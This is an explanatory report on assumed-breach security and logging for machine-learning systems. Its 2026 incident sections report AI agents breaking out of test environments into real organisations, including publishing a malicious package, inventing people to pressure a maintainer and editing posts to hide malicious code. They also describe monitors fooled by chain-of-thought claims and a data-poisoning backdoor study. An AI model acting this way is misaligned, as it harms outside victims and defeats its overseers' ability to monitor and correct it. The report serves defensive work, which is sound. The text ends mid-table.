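# Assumed breach and the logging of model behaviour in machine-learning security

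## What assumed breach means and what a machine-learning system can record

Assumed breach is a computer security practice in which an organisation plans and tests a system as if an attacker already had access to part of it. The organisation still tries to keep attackers out, but it also prepares for the possibility that it has failed and does not yet know. Much of that preparation consists of keeping logs, which are time-ordered records that a system writes as events happen. A web server's log, for instance, may hold one line per page visit, with the time, the visitor's network address and the name of the page.

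Developers of machine-learning systems can record both what people and programs do to a model and what the model itself does. If someone tampers with a model's training data in March and nobody notices until the model misbehaves in October, the discovery delay (the time between the start of a compromise and its discovery) is seven months. An investigator in October has to work from whatever the developers recorded in March, when they suspected nothing.

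### From the perimeter to assumed breach

For a long time, most organisations defended their networks at the edge. A firewall filtered traffic between the private network and the internet, and anyone who got past it with a valid password could reach much of what was inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the trusted zone behind such a barrier to the gate area of an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. An attacker who gets inside can move freely from one internal machine to the next, which security staff call "lateral movement". Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

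The perimeter model also produces poor records. A firewall can log only the traffic that crosses the boundary, so it misses an attacker using a stolen account to copy files between internal servers. That is usually the part of an intrusion that investigators most want to trace.

The best-known early statement of the alternative came from Debora Plunkett, who headed the Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that protects national security networks. At a computer security forum in 2010, Plunkett said that the agency had to design its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", according to Fox News. eWeek dates the remark to 16 December. By then WikiLeaks had begun to release a cache of 250,000 US diplomatic cables, and the suspected source was an Army private, someone already inside the perimeter. Plunkett declined to discuss that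 case. She also said that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed, and that the NSA used auditing to hunt for intrusions. These points matter more for logging than the quoted remark does, because if the best intruders escape notice while they are at work, defenders need some way of finding them later.

Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote a day later that the statement "wasn't exactly a revelation", since sound security had always allowed for breaches. That seems fair as a point about engineering, but it was unusual for the agency responsible for the networks to say so in public. At the same forum, Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, went further and said that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found intruders in every system of consequence. That is a sweeping claim, and McConnell by then led the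 intelligence business of a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

Microsoft turned the assumption into a routine. Its blog post *Red Teaming* (11 November 2014) announced a white paper on the company's "Assume Breach" strategy. In iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, a manager named Walton explained that most of the money was going on preventing a breach, and that Walton had realised the company had to think about how to respond to one.

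A "red team" of Microsoft employees attacks the company's live systems with the methods of real adversaries, without warning the engineering and operations staff. A separate "blue team" has to find the traces, raise the alarm, work out how far the intrusion reached, remove the attackers and recover. Afterwards, according to Microsoft, the two teams disclose everything to each other. This disclosure makes the exercise a good test of logs, because the defenders can compare what the logs captured with what the attackers know they did. The share of relevant events that a log captured is its coverage. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, lists forensics, recovery and continuous monitoring among the skills that the company practises.

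The same assumption appears in government guidance under the name "zero trust". Rose and colleagues trace the idea to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 publicised the case against relying on network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. In a zero-trust architecture, no user, device or program is trusted just for being on the internal network, and the system checks each request for access. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) calls zero trust an "assumed breach" security model.

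The same document describes how the system decides whether to grant access. It checks the user, the device and the context, such as the time of day and earlier behaviour, together against the policy for the requested data. It then allows or refuses access and logs the request and the decision. Every request is therefore logged, including those that look innocent, which is a large change from logging at the network perimeter. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) repeats the principle in nearly the same words: continuously log, inspect and monitor all configuration changes, resource accesses and traffic.

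Zero trust is a way of designing access controls, and assumed breach is the broader habit of planning that leads to zero trust, red-team exercises and long-lived logs. Neither requires an organisation to abandon its firewalls, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of old and new approaches.

Under the definition, the attacker has access to only part of the system. Plunkett, by contrast, spoke of assuming that all the components were unsafe. Taken literally, this leaves a defender with nothing to rely on, since the logs would be as suspect as everything else. A workable plan has to specify which parts the defender will still trust and why. The NSA also warns that administrators may tire of always assuming that a breach is under way, and that the benefits fade if they do.

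### The life of a model and the records it leaves

In 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners from sixteen other countries. The guidelines divide the life of an AI system into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. For a large language model, like those behind today's chatbots, smaller stages show more clearly where records come from.

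**Data collection.** Developers gather text, code and images, filter them and sometimes pay people to label them. An attacker can "poison" the data at this stage by planting examples that will make the finished model fail or obey a hidden signal. Useful records include the source of each dataset and a history of changes to it. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* recommend tools that log the author, time and date of every change and can restore earlier versions, because datasets change all the time for legitimate purposes and a malicious edit is hard to pick out. Developers can also store a hash, a short fingerprint of a file or record that changes if the content changes. Comparing hashes shows whether a dataset has changed, but developers need the other records to tell whether the change was authorised.

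At the start of pretraining, the model's weights, a large set of numbers, have random values. A training program shows the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. This stage can leave records of the training code version, the settings, the order of the data, the error over time, and who logged in to the machines. Engineers keep much of this for debugging, without intruders in mind. Together, the records form the model's lineage, which links a particular trained model to the data, code and settings that produced it.

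In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Each attempt can leave a transcript, a full record of the run that includes inputs, outputs, tool calls and any chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before an answer or action. A tool call is a model's request to run a command, search, read a file or act on another system. Developers can store the score and the grader's version with the transcript. They need both because someone who tampers with the grader changes the model without altering its data.

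The NCSC states that its principles do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, because developers build such systems in a fundamentally different way. It adds that these systems probably need further security measures. This is a serious omission for current language models, because reinforcement learning is the part of training in which they practise using tools.

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training, mainly so that they can resume after a crash. An investigator can also test a series of checkpoints to narrow down when a behaviour appeared. NCSC and CISA advise developers to compute hashes or digital signatures for weights, datasets and checkpoints as soon as training ends, so that later users can verify that the files are genuine.

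Before release, developers evaluate the model's abilities and test it for dangerous behaviour. The record should include the questions, the complete answers, the scores and the hash of the checkpoint tested. Without that hash, nobody can later show that the deployed model is the one that passed.

Once a model is deployed, users and other programs send it requests, and the system can record the inputs, the outputs, the tool calls, the account behind each request and the version of the model that answered. NCSC and CISA recommend logging inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that an operator can audit, investigate and repair a compromise. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) extended zero trust to AI systems, and according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*, the agency also wants logs of errors and intermediate states. Some models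 keep learning from their users after release. NCSC advises treating each retrained version as a new model, so the records of data and training start again.

Operators may still need a model's records after they take it out of service. NCSC asks them to consider how long they may have to explain or defend actions they took based on the model's output, and whether they would need the security logs, the weights or the training data to do it. Their answers help to set the retention period, the time a log is kept before deletion.

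### Blocking, alerting and reconstructing

A record of the same event can serve different purposes. Suppose a model issues a tool call to read a file of passwords. A control program that examines the call before it runs can block it. If the call runs, a monitoring program may detect it a minute later and page an engineer. If neither happens, the record may sit in storage until someone discovers months later that an outsider has been using those passwords.

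Blocking and alerting are both forms of real-time monitoring, which means examining events as they occur so that a person or an automated system can intervene. Blocking has to be fast and can only use what is known before the action. Alerting allows a little more time, but people have to review the alerts, so the threshold for raising one cannot be too low. One of Microsoft's security responders described the job as looking for anomalous behaviour in log events from hundreds of thousands of machines. At that scale, even a tiny rate of false alarms would produce more alerts than a team could handle.

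From here on, this report deals with reconstruction, which can take weeks. Reconstruction needs more complete logs than detection does, because an investigator cannot go back and collect a detail that nobody recorded, and the logs have to be kept until someone needs them. Zero-trust guidance mostly treats logs as a means of detection. The NSA, for example, describes the entry for each access decision as an input to later analysis of suspicious activity. The NCSC addresses reconstruction more directly. Its monitoring principle calls for log data good enough to investigate a compromise "even if not identified immediately", which makes logs useful even when nobody watches them live.

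### Two differences from ordinary software

All of this applies to a payroll system as much as to a language model, up to a point, but one difference is where harmful behaviour can reside. If an attacker adds a back door to ordinary software, some line of code opens it, and a reviewer can in principle find that line. NCSC and CISA define machine learning as software that picks up patterns without a human having programmed the rules. A poisoned model's back door is spread over unlabelled weights that may number in the billions. Researchers can recover parts of what a network computes, but nobody can read a whole network as a programmer reads source code. Testing can also miss the back door, because it may respond only to a phrase that the testers never try.

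A hash shows only whether a file has changed since the hash was computed, so a model that learned a back door during training will pass the check every time. Because inspecting a finished model establishes so little, defenders have to rely more on its lineage, the record of how it was made. Lineage therefore matters more for a model than for a payroll program.

The other difference is that the intruder may be the model itself. An agent is a model that pursues a task through a series of tool calls, choosing each step in light of the last. Rose and colleagues already included applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" whose requests a system must check. But a conventional application follows its code, and when it attacks something, the usual explanation is a bug or a person who has taken it over. An agent can exceed its operators' intentions with no outsider involved, as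 happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

The closest match in the older guidance is the NSA's scenario of a malicious insider, who passes every identity check because the credentials are real. The defence is to keep permissions narrow and watch what the account does. NCSC and CISA similarly advise developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) lists corrupted training data and "excessive agency", the power to act without a human in the loop, among the threats to government systems.

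Agents complicate the simplest field in a log, which records who performed an action. If ten agents share an employee's account, the log will list all their actions under the employee's name. NIST has begun to address the underlying problem in a series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second part. An agent's transcript may include its chain of thought, whereas investigators of a human break-in rarely have a comparable record of the intruder's reasoning. Investigators still have to check the chain of thought against logs that the agent did not write.

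## Why keep logs that nobody is watching

Principle 3.2 of the NCSC's machine learning principles sets four goals. The operator should know what normal inputs look like, be able to audit the system's inputs and outputs, have a procedure for security incidents, and keep logs that can support a late investigation. The last goal is the hardest to defend in a budget, because it means paying to keep records that nobody may ever open.

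Under the same principle, NCSC advises operators to retain flagged behaviour for audit and review it regularly. This advice is narrower than the goal, because an operator who kept only flagged behaviour would lose the events that no detector recognised, and those make up most of an unnoticed compromise. Meeting the goal means also keeping a lot of material that looked innocent when the system recorded it.

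### Late discovery and the retention period

The simplest argument for keeping unwatched logs is that people often discover a compromise late, when the operator may already have deleted the relevant part of the log. To illustrate how much the retention period matters, suppose that discovery delays average 60 days and follow an exponential distribution. An intrusion still hidden today then has the same chance of being discovered tomorrow, no matter how long it has already lasted.

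The share of incidents that someone finds within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). If the operator deletes every entry after 30 days, the log still holds the start of an incident only when someone finds the incident within 30 days, which happens in 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, of cases. With a retention period of 180 days, the figure is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The table gives the share of incidents whose start is still in the log at discovery, for average delays of 60 and 120 days.

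| Retention period | Average delay of 60 days | Average delay of 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 22% |
| 90 days | 78% | 53% |
| 180 days | 95% | 78% |
| 365 days | 99.8% | 95% |

The right-hand column matters because nobody knows the true average. Organisations can measure delays only for the incidents they find, so the measured average leaves out intrusions that stay hidden and is too low. The figures also assume that the operator stops deleting logs on the day of discovery. If the operator takes ten days to do so, a 30-day log covers only the 20 days before discovery, and the 39% falls to 28%.

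If an investigator has only the logs from the later part of an incident, they may be enough to show what the intruder took, but the record of how the intruder got in is usually missing. Without that record, the operator cannot be sure of having fixed the weakness the intruder used.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which US investigators link to China, broke into the Microsoft Exchange Online email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which a panel of US officials and industry experts wrote after interviewing 20 organisations.

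When someone signs in to a Microsoft mailbox, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021, and the group used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open corporate and government mail too.

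The US State Department detected the intrusion with a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. It had this log because it paid for a premium licence. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening mailboxes with the ones that normally did so. On 16 June 2023 the rule raised several alerts. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been mistaken for normal use, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

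That was live alerting, so it supports watching logs rather than just storing them. It was also exceptional, as the Board heard that few organisations analysed this bulky log in detail and that few if any of the other victims had paid for it.

Those other victims had trouble measuring the damage. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department on 23 June that the group had accessed its email, and at first dated the access to 21 June. Microsoft later supplied audit logs that moved the date back to 6 June. When Commerce asked for more, Microsoft enabled premium logging for the department, but this only recorded activity from that day on. Microsoft had never collected the earlier data because Commerce had not held the licence at the time. Investigators at Britain's NCSC had the same problem when they tried to check what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

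CISA then imitated the intrusion as closely as it could without the stolen key. It concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. Commerce would therefore have had the evidence it lacked if the log had been running, even if nobody there was reading it. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logging by default and at no extra charge.

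The case also shows how an old log entry can later become evidence of an attack. In May, a forged token looked like any other because its Microsoft signature was valid. By late June, Microsoft knew that someone had stolen the 2016 key and that its own identity system no longer signed anything with it, so any token signed with that key had to be a forgery. Staff could then search the logs for the signature, which helped them establish how far the group had reached. Security staff call such a sign an indicator of compromise. Defenders often learn an indicator only after the intrusion, and it is of little use for finding earlier victims if the logs from that period are gone.

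Microsoft put the start of the intrusion at 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, since that date rested on logs with a standard retention period of 30 days. The State Department noticed the first anomalies on 15 June, 31 days after Microsoft's start date. When the earliest known event is so close to the limit of the retention period, an investigator cannot easily tell whether the intrusion began then or earlier, before the surviving logs start.

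The larger gap concerns the theft of the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation. In this explanation, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of memory containing the key, and Storm-0558 reached the snapshot through an engineer's account that it controlled that year. Microsoft said at the time that it had no logs of the theft. It later realised that it had found no snapshot containing the key either, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

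The Board considered losing a key by unknown means far more serious than just losing a key, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that led to the loss. No one could rule out that the group had also taken other keys.

If Storm-0558 stole the key during its 2021 intrusion, which ended that August, at least about 650 days passed before anyone noticed. Under the exponential distribution assumed above, a delay that long would occur about once in 50,000 incidents. Real delays very probably have a longer tail than that distribution, particularly when the intruder is a patient intelligence service, which would make the 95% figure for a 180-day log too high.

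### Showing what an intruder did not touch

An organisation that has suffered a break-in also has to decide what it can still trust. If it has no record of what the intruder opened, it is prudent to treat everything the intruder could reach as stolen, which means replacing every password and warning every partner. A good log can narrow down what has to be treated as stolen.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had to do this twice in 2026. AI companies give it access to unreleased models, so they had an interest in the answer. In March, according to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a rented server behind a login page that failed without warning, leaving the server open to the internet. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service, and the agent revealed it. The attacker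 used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks.

METR's staff then had to establish whether the attacker had taken anything beyond the key. They kept a complete copy of the server's disk, went through the evidence by hand and with AI agents, and found no wider compromise. They also had an outside security firm check their findings.

The other incident, in May, was harder to assess. Attackers were probing METR's public systems while a bug in its website made unpublished evaluation data reachable, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had put in the database by accident. METR had evidence that the attackers had incidentally accessed the faulty page. It considered it highly unlikely that they had obtained the sensitive outputs, because they would have had to discover the bug, work out how to exploit it and find the right records without causing a single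 error message.

This inference is reasonable, but it depends on what the log covers. Suppose a log captures 90% of events at random, and stealing a file would take five steps. The chance that the log missed all five is one in 100,000, so an empty log would be strong evidence that nobody took the file. But gaps in real logs are seldom random. If nobody switched on logging for database queries, the log will miss every query, and the absence of queries from the log is no evidence that none were made. METR later extended its logging to cover more database queries and more API usage.

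### Searching old transcripts after July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Other developers learned from the disclosure what to look for in records they already held, much as Microsoft had from the stolen key. A retrospective search is a search of stored logs for an incident that nobody noticed when it happened.

Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a review of 141,006 stored runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Within a day, staff had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems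 of real organisations. The oldest dated from April, roughly three months earlier.

In every case Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

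When Anthropic contacted the three organisations, the two it reached had not noticed anything. In a break-in, the victim usually holds whatever logs there are, and the intruder's records are out of reach. Here the developer had stored a full transcript of the attack, and the victims learned of the attack because someone eventually searched the developer's records.

The search also depended on Anthropic having kept complete records. If the company had kept only a random 1% of its runs to save storage, the chance of keeping at least one of the six would have been about 6%. Saving only the beginning of each run would have done little better. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the security company that built the exercises, reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often hundreds of turns in.

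Even so, Anthropic's first search was incomplete. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic said it had used an AI agent to gather the relevant transcripts quickly and had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR's planned independent investigation. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The transcript was at least six months old by then, so a 180-day retention period would already have removed it.

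The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with security. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the known cases again is a useful but limited check, because Anthropic built the search after studying those cases. The search might do worse on other kinds of incidents, such as sabotage that never touched the internet.

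Other developers learned of incidents through their partners. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July of a similar case, in which an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a security test and attacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to the company's chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and promised a full retrospective. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

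An alarm did go off at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the alarm to the morning of 28 July, when security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The agents had begun to misbehave on 25 July, so discovery took about three days, compared with three to seven months for the oldest of Anthropic's cases. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

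But the alarm led AISI's staff to only one run, so they searched the transcripts of all 122 runs for others, using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the worst, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Live monitoring allowed AISI to start investigating early, and it used the stored transcripts to find out how far the problem extended. AISI is now auditing its earlier evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

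AISI's transcripts also tied 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This would have been difficult with outside evidence alone. OpenAI reports that its model found and reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so GitHub's records alone might well have pointed to a single culprit. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, so an investigator who had only the public page would have started from the edited version.

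### Asking the old logs a new question

Developers can also use stored transcripts to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the run took place. While studying its incidents, Anthropic noticed what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with the task. Mythos 5 had repeatedly explained away signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had not been tracking this tendency closely, but it had kept transcripts from training and could use them to estimate how often milder forms had occurred. For Mythos 5, the estimate was 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late.

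The falling rate is evidence against the simplest explanation, that reinforcement learning strengthened the habit by rewarding it. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, but the old transcripts let it test this explanation without training the model again.

Anthropic also used the same records to correct itself. In July it had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, a claim based largely on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Researchers later restarted the model from points within the stored transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs.

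METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this kind of work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR is asking for access to complete transcripts and permission to run classifiers (programs that sort records into categories) on past training data. Investigators could then count how often a model had behaved similarly during training, but only if the developer has kept the training records as well as those of the incident.

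### The arithmetic of a retrospective search

Rare events are hard to find in a large archive, even with a good detector. In a hypothetical archive of 10 million transcripts, 20 contain a real incident. A classifier that reads them all has a recall (the share of real incidents it flags) of 90% and a false-positive rate (the share of transcripts without an incident that it flags) of 0.1%. It will flag 18 of the 20 incidents and about 10,000 other transcripts, so fewer than one flag in 500 is real. If a person needs half an hour to check each flag, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

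A second filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% can then screen the flagged transcripts. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, about 16 real incidents and about 100 false alarms remain. One person could check these in a week and a half. The two filters have a combined recall of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so they miss about four of the 20 incidents.

A search that finds nothing is decent evidence against several incidents but fairly weak evidence against a single one. The combined search has a 19% chance of missing a single incident, but if the archive held two, the chance of missing both would be 0.19 squared, or under 4%. This holds only for the kind of incident on which somebody has measured the search's recall.

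The assumption most likely to fail is that the two filters make independent errors. Irregular points out that security exercises are full of attacks the model is supposed to carry out, and that most existing classifiers flag these too. Two such classifiers would make the same mistakes on the same transcripts. If the second filter also flagged half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 5,000 would remain. A filter can't separate improper attacks from proper ones without information about the design of the exercise, in particular which machines the model was allowed to attack, so the operator has to store that information with the transcript.

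Different filters can also miss the same things. Anthropic replayed the incidents through one of its offline monitors, a model that reads transcripts afterwards. On the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought repeatedly included the claim that the environment was a simulation and the monitor accepted it. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the rate rose to about 50%.

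The opposite happened with Anthropic's internal research model. The monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. It would therefore be sensible to use one filter that reads the chain of thought and another that does not, so an archive has to keep both the chain of thought and the material outside it.

Anthropic's own search fits the two-stage pattern, but its first stage was much looser. It sent 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to the second stage. To cut those to 100 for people to read, the second stage would need a false-positive rate of about one in 90,000. Such a loose first stage would be impractical in a live monitor that blocks actions, because it would keep interrupting legitimate work. A retrospective search doesn't interrupt any work, and its operators can rerun it when they have a better classifier.

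### Do unread logs give false comfort?

A serious objection is that a log nobody reads prevents nothing, and keeping one may lead an organisation to think it has dealt with the problem. The cases above support this objection. METR's attacker ran up enormous usage for three weeks, and staff took the odd errors for the ordinary noise of large evaluations. OpenAI concedes that some early signals in the Hugging Face case could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic stored transcripts of real attacks for months while the victims knew nothing about them.

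Reading the logs earlier would have helped in at least some of these cases. Anthropic's incident runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that took an hour to raise the alarm could still have stopped most of them early. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs among the measures that would have helped expose the problem sooner. AISI says much the same about its own incident, although its alarm came within days.

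The objection is right that an archive is not a means of detection, and an organisation or auditor that treats it as one is mistaken. But that is not a reason to stop keeping it. Deleting the transcripts would not have led anyone at Anthropic to watch the runs live. The search in July would have found nothing, and the victims would never have heard about the attacks. The objection would be stronger if money for storage came out of the monitoring budget. Storage does cost money, and it carries a privacy risk, but the organisations that disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 did not treat storage and monitoring as competing options. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes to both containment and monitoring, AISI is building monitors that can block an action during a test, and METR added alerts for unusual use of its keys while it widened its logging.

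Old transcripts also help improve live monitoring, because they supply real attacks to test it on. Anthropic ran its incidents through a classifier that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the incident involving the internal research model, which looked much more like an ordinary exercise. That low rate exposed a weakness that invented examples could not have shown with the same confidence.

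The objection still holds in part. When nobody reads a log, nobody notices that it has stopped recording or that part of the archive is missing from the index. Anthropic's first search failed in roughly this way, because it did not include the existing transcripts of the January incident. Staff found them only because they had to hand the material to someone else. An operator can guard against this with little effort by occasionally picking a past run and trying to retrieve its complete record.

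## Planning and testing as if the training pipeline were already compromised

Even with complete logs of an intrusion, a developer may have no clean version to restore. To prepare for that, planners list the assets in the training pipeline: the data, the labelling, the code and packages, the training cluster, the checkpoints, the model registry (a catalogue of approved versions), the evaluation sandbox (an isolated test environment), the serving system and the outside vendors. For each asset, they assume an intruder already controls it and work out what the intruder could reach from there, which record would show it, and what known-good state they could return to. A known-good state is a saved version that the developer has a specific reason to think is clean, usually because it predates the intrusion and still matches a hash stored elsewhere.

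The planners do not ask how the intruder got in, so they avoid a long argument about how likely each attack is. Likelihood still matters when the developer decides what to pay for.

### Poisoned documents, an intern and hijacked packages

The best evidence on training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The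 attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant them and requires hardly any more work.

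The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

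Gibberish is a mild harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The figure of 250 may therefore not carry over to other attacks or much larger models. But even several times that many poisoned documents would be very hard to find by spot checks. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, equivalent to some 155 million documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones. If 250 of those were poisoned, someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one.

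Insiders are a threat too. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* dates the dismissal to August. In the company's version, reported in TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), a doctoral student surnamed Tian tampered with a research project's code in June and July out of anger over how resources were allocated. Tian has repeatedly denied the allegation.

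The headline on Rogelberg's article put the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Legal experts told the Chinese press that this amount matched the direct losses, including wasted computing power. When the accused denies everything, the employer needs an access log and accounts that people do not share to show who did it.

The third threat comes from the packages a pipeline installs. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. The malware ran on installation, collected passwords and keys, and sent them to a remote server.

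PyPI's incident report (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM says the packages were up for about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the packages were available. The source of the count Willison cites also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM. About 88% of them did not restrict its version enough to exclude the malicious release, so a developer could have installed it without having heard of LiteLLM.

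A month later, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library that runs the training itself. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3 to assume their environment might be compromised. They told users to replace every exposed credential, rebuild from a known clean state, go back to version 2.6.1 and review their logs. The advice is sound, but users can follow it only if they already have a clean state and logs. The attacks have continued. In November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that attackers had taken about half an hour to release two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents.

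### A compromise table for a small pipeline

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, describes a mid-size software company that takes an openly available classification model and trains it further to detect fraudulent payments. Suppose that this company retrains the model every week on 200,000 transactions labelled by ten contractors, and rents its training machines. Suppose also that an intruder wants payments with a certain reference code to pass as legitimate. The table works through the company's assets on these assumptions.

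| Asset under the intruder's control | What the intruder could reach | Record that would show it | Known-good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Every model trained on the dataset | Change history with author and time; hash of each version | Last version before the first unexplained change |
| Labelling | The labels in one contractor's batches | Contractor's identity on each label; second opinions on a sample | Dataset without that contractor's labels, then relabelled |
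| Code and packages | Everything the training job can read, including credentials | Code history; list of installed packages with hashes | Last reviewed code and package list, on a rebuilt machine |
| Training cluster | Data, code and weights in use | Logins, submitted jobs and outgoing connections, stored off the cluster | New machines built from a stored image |
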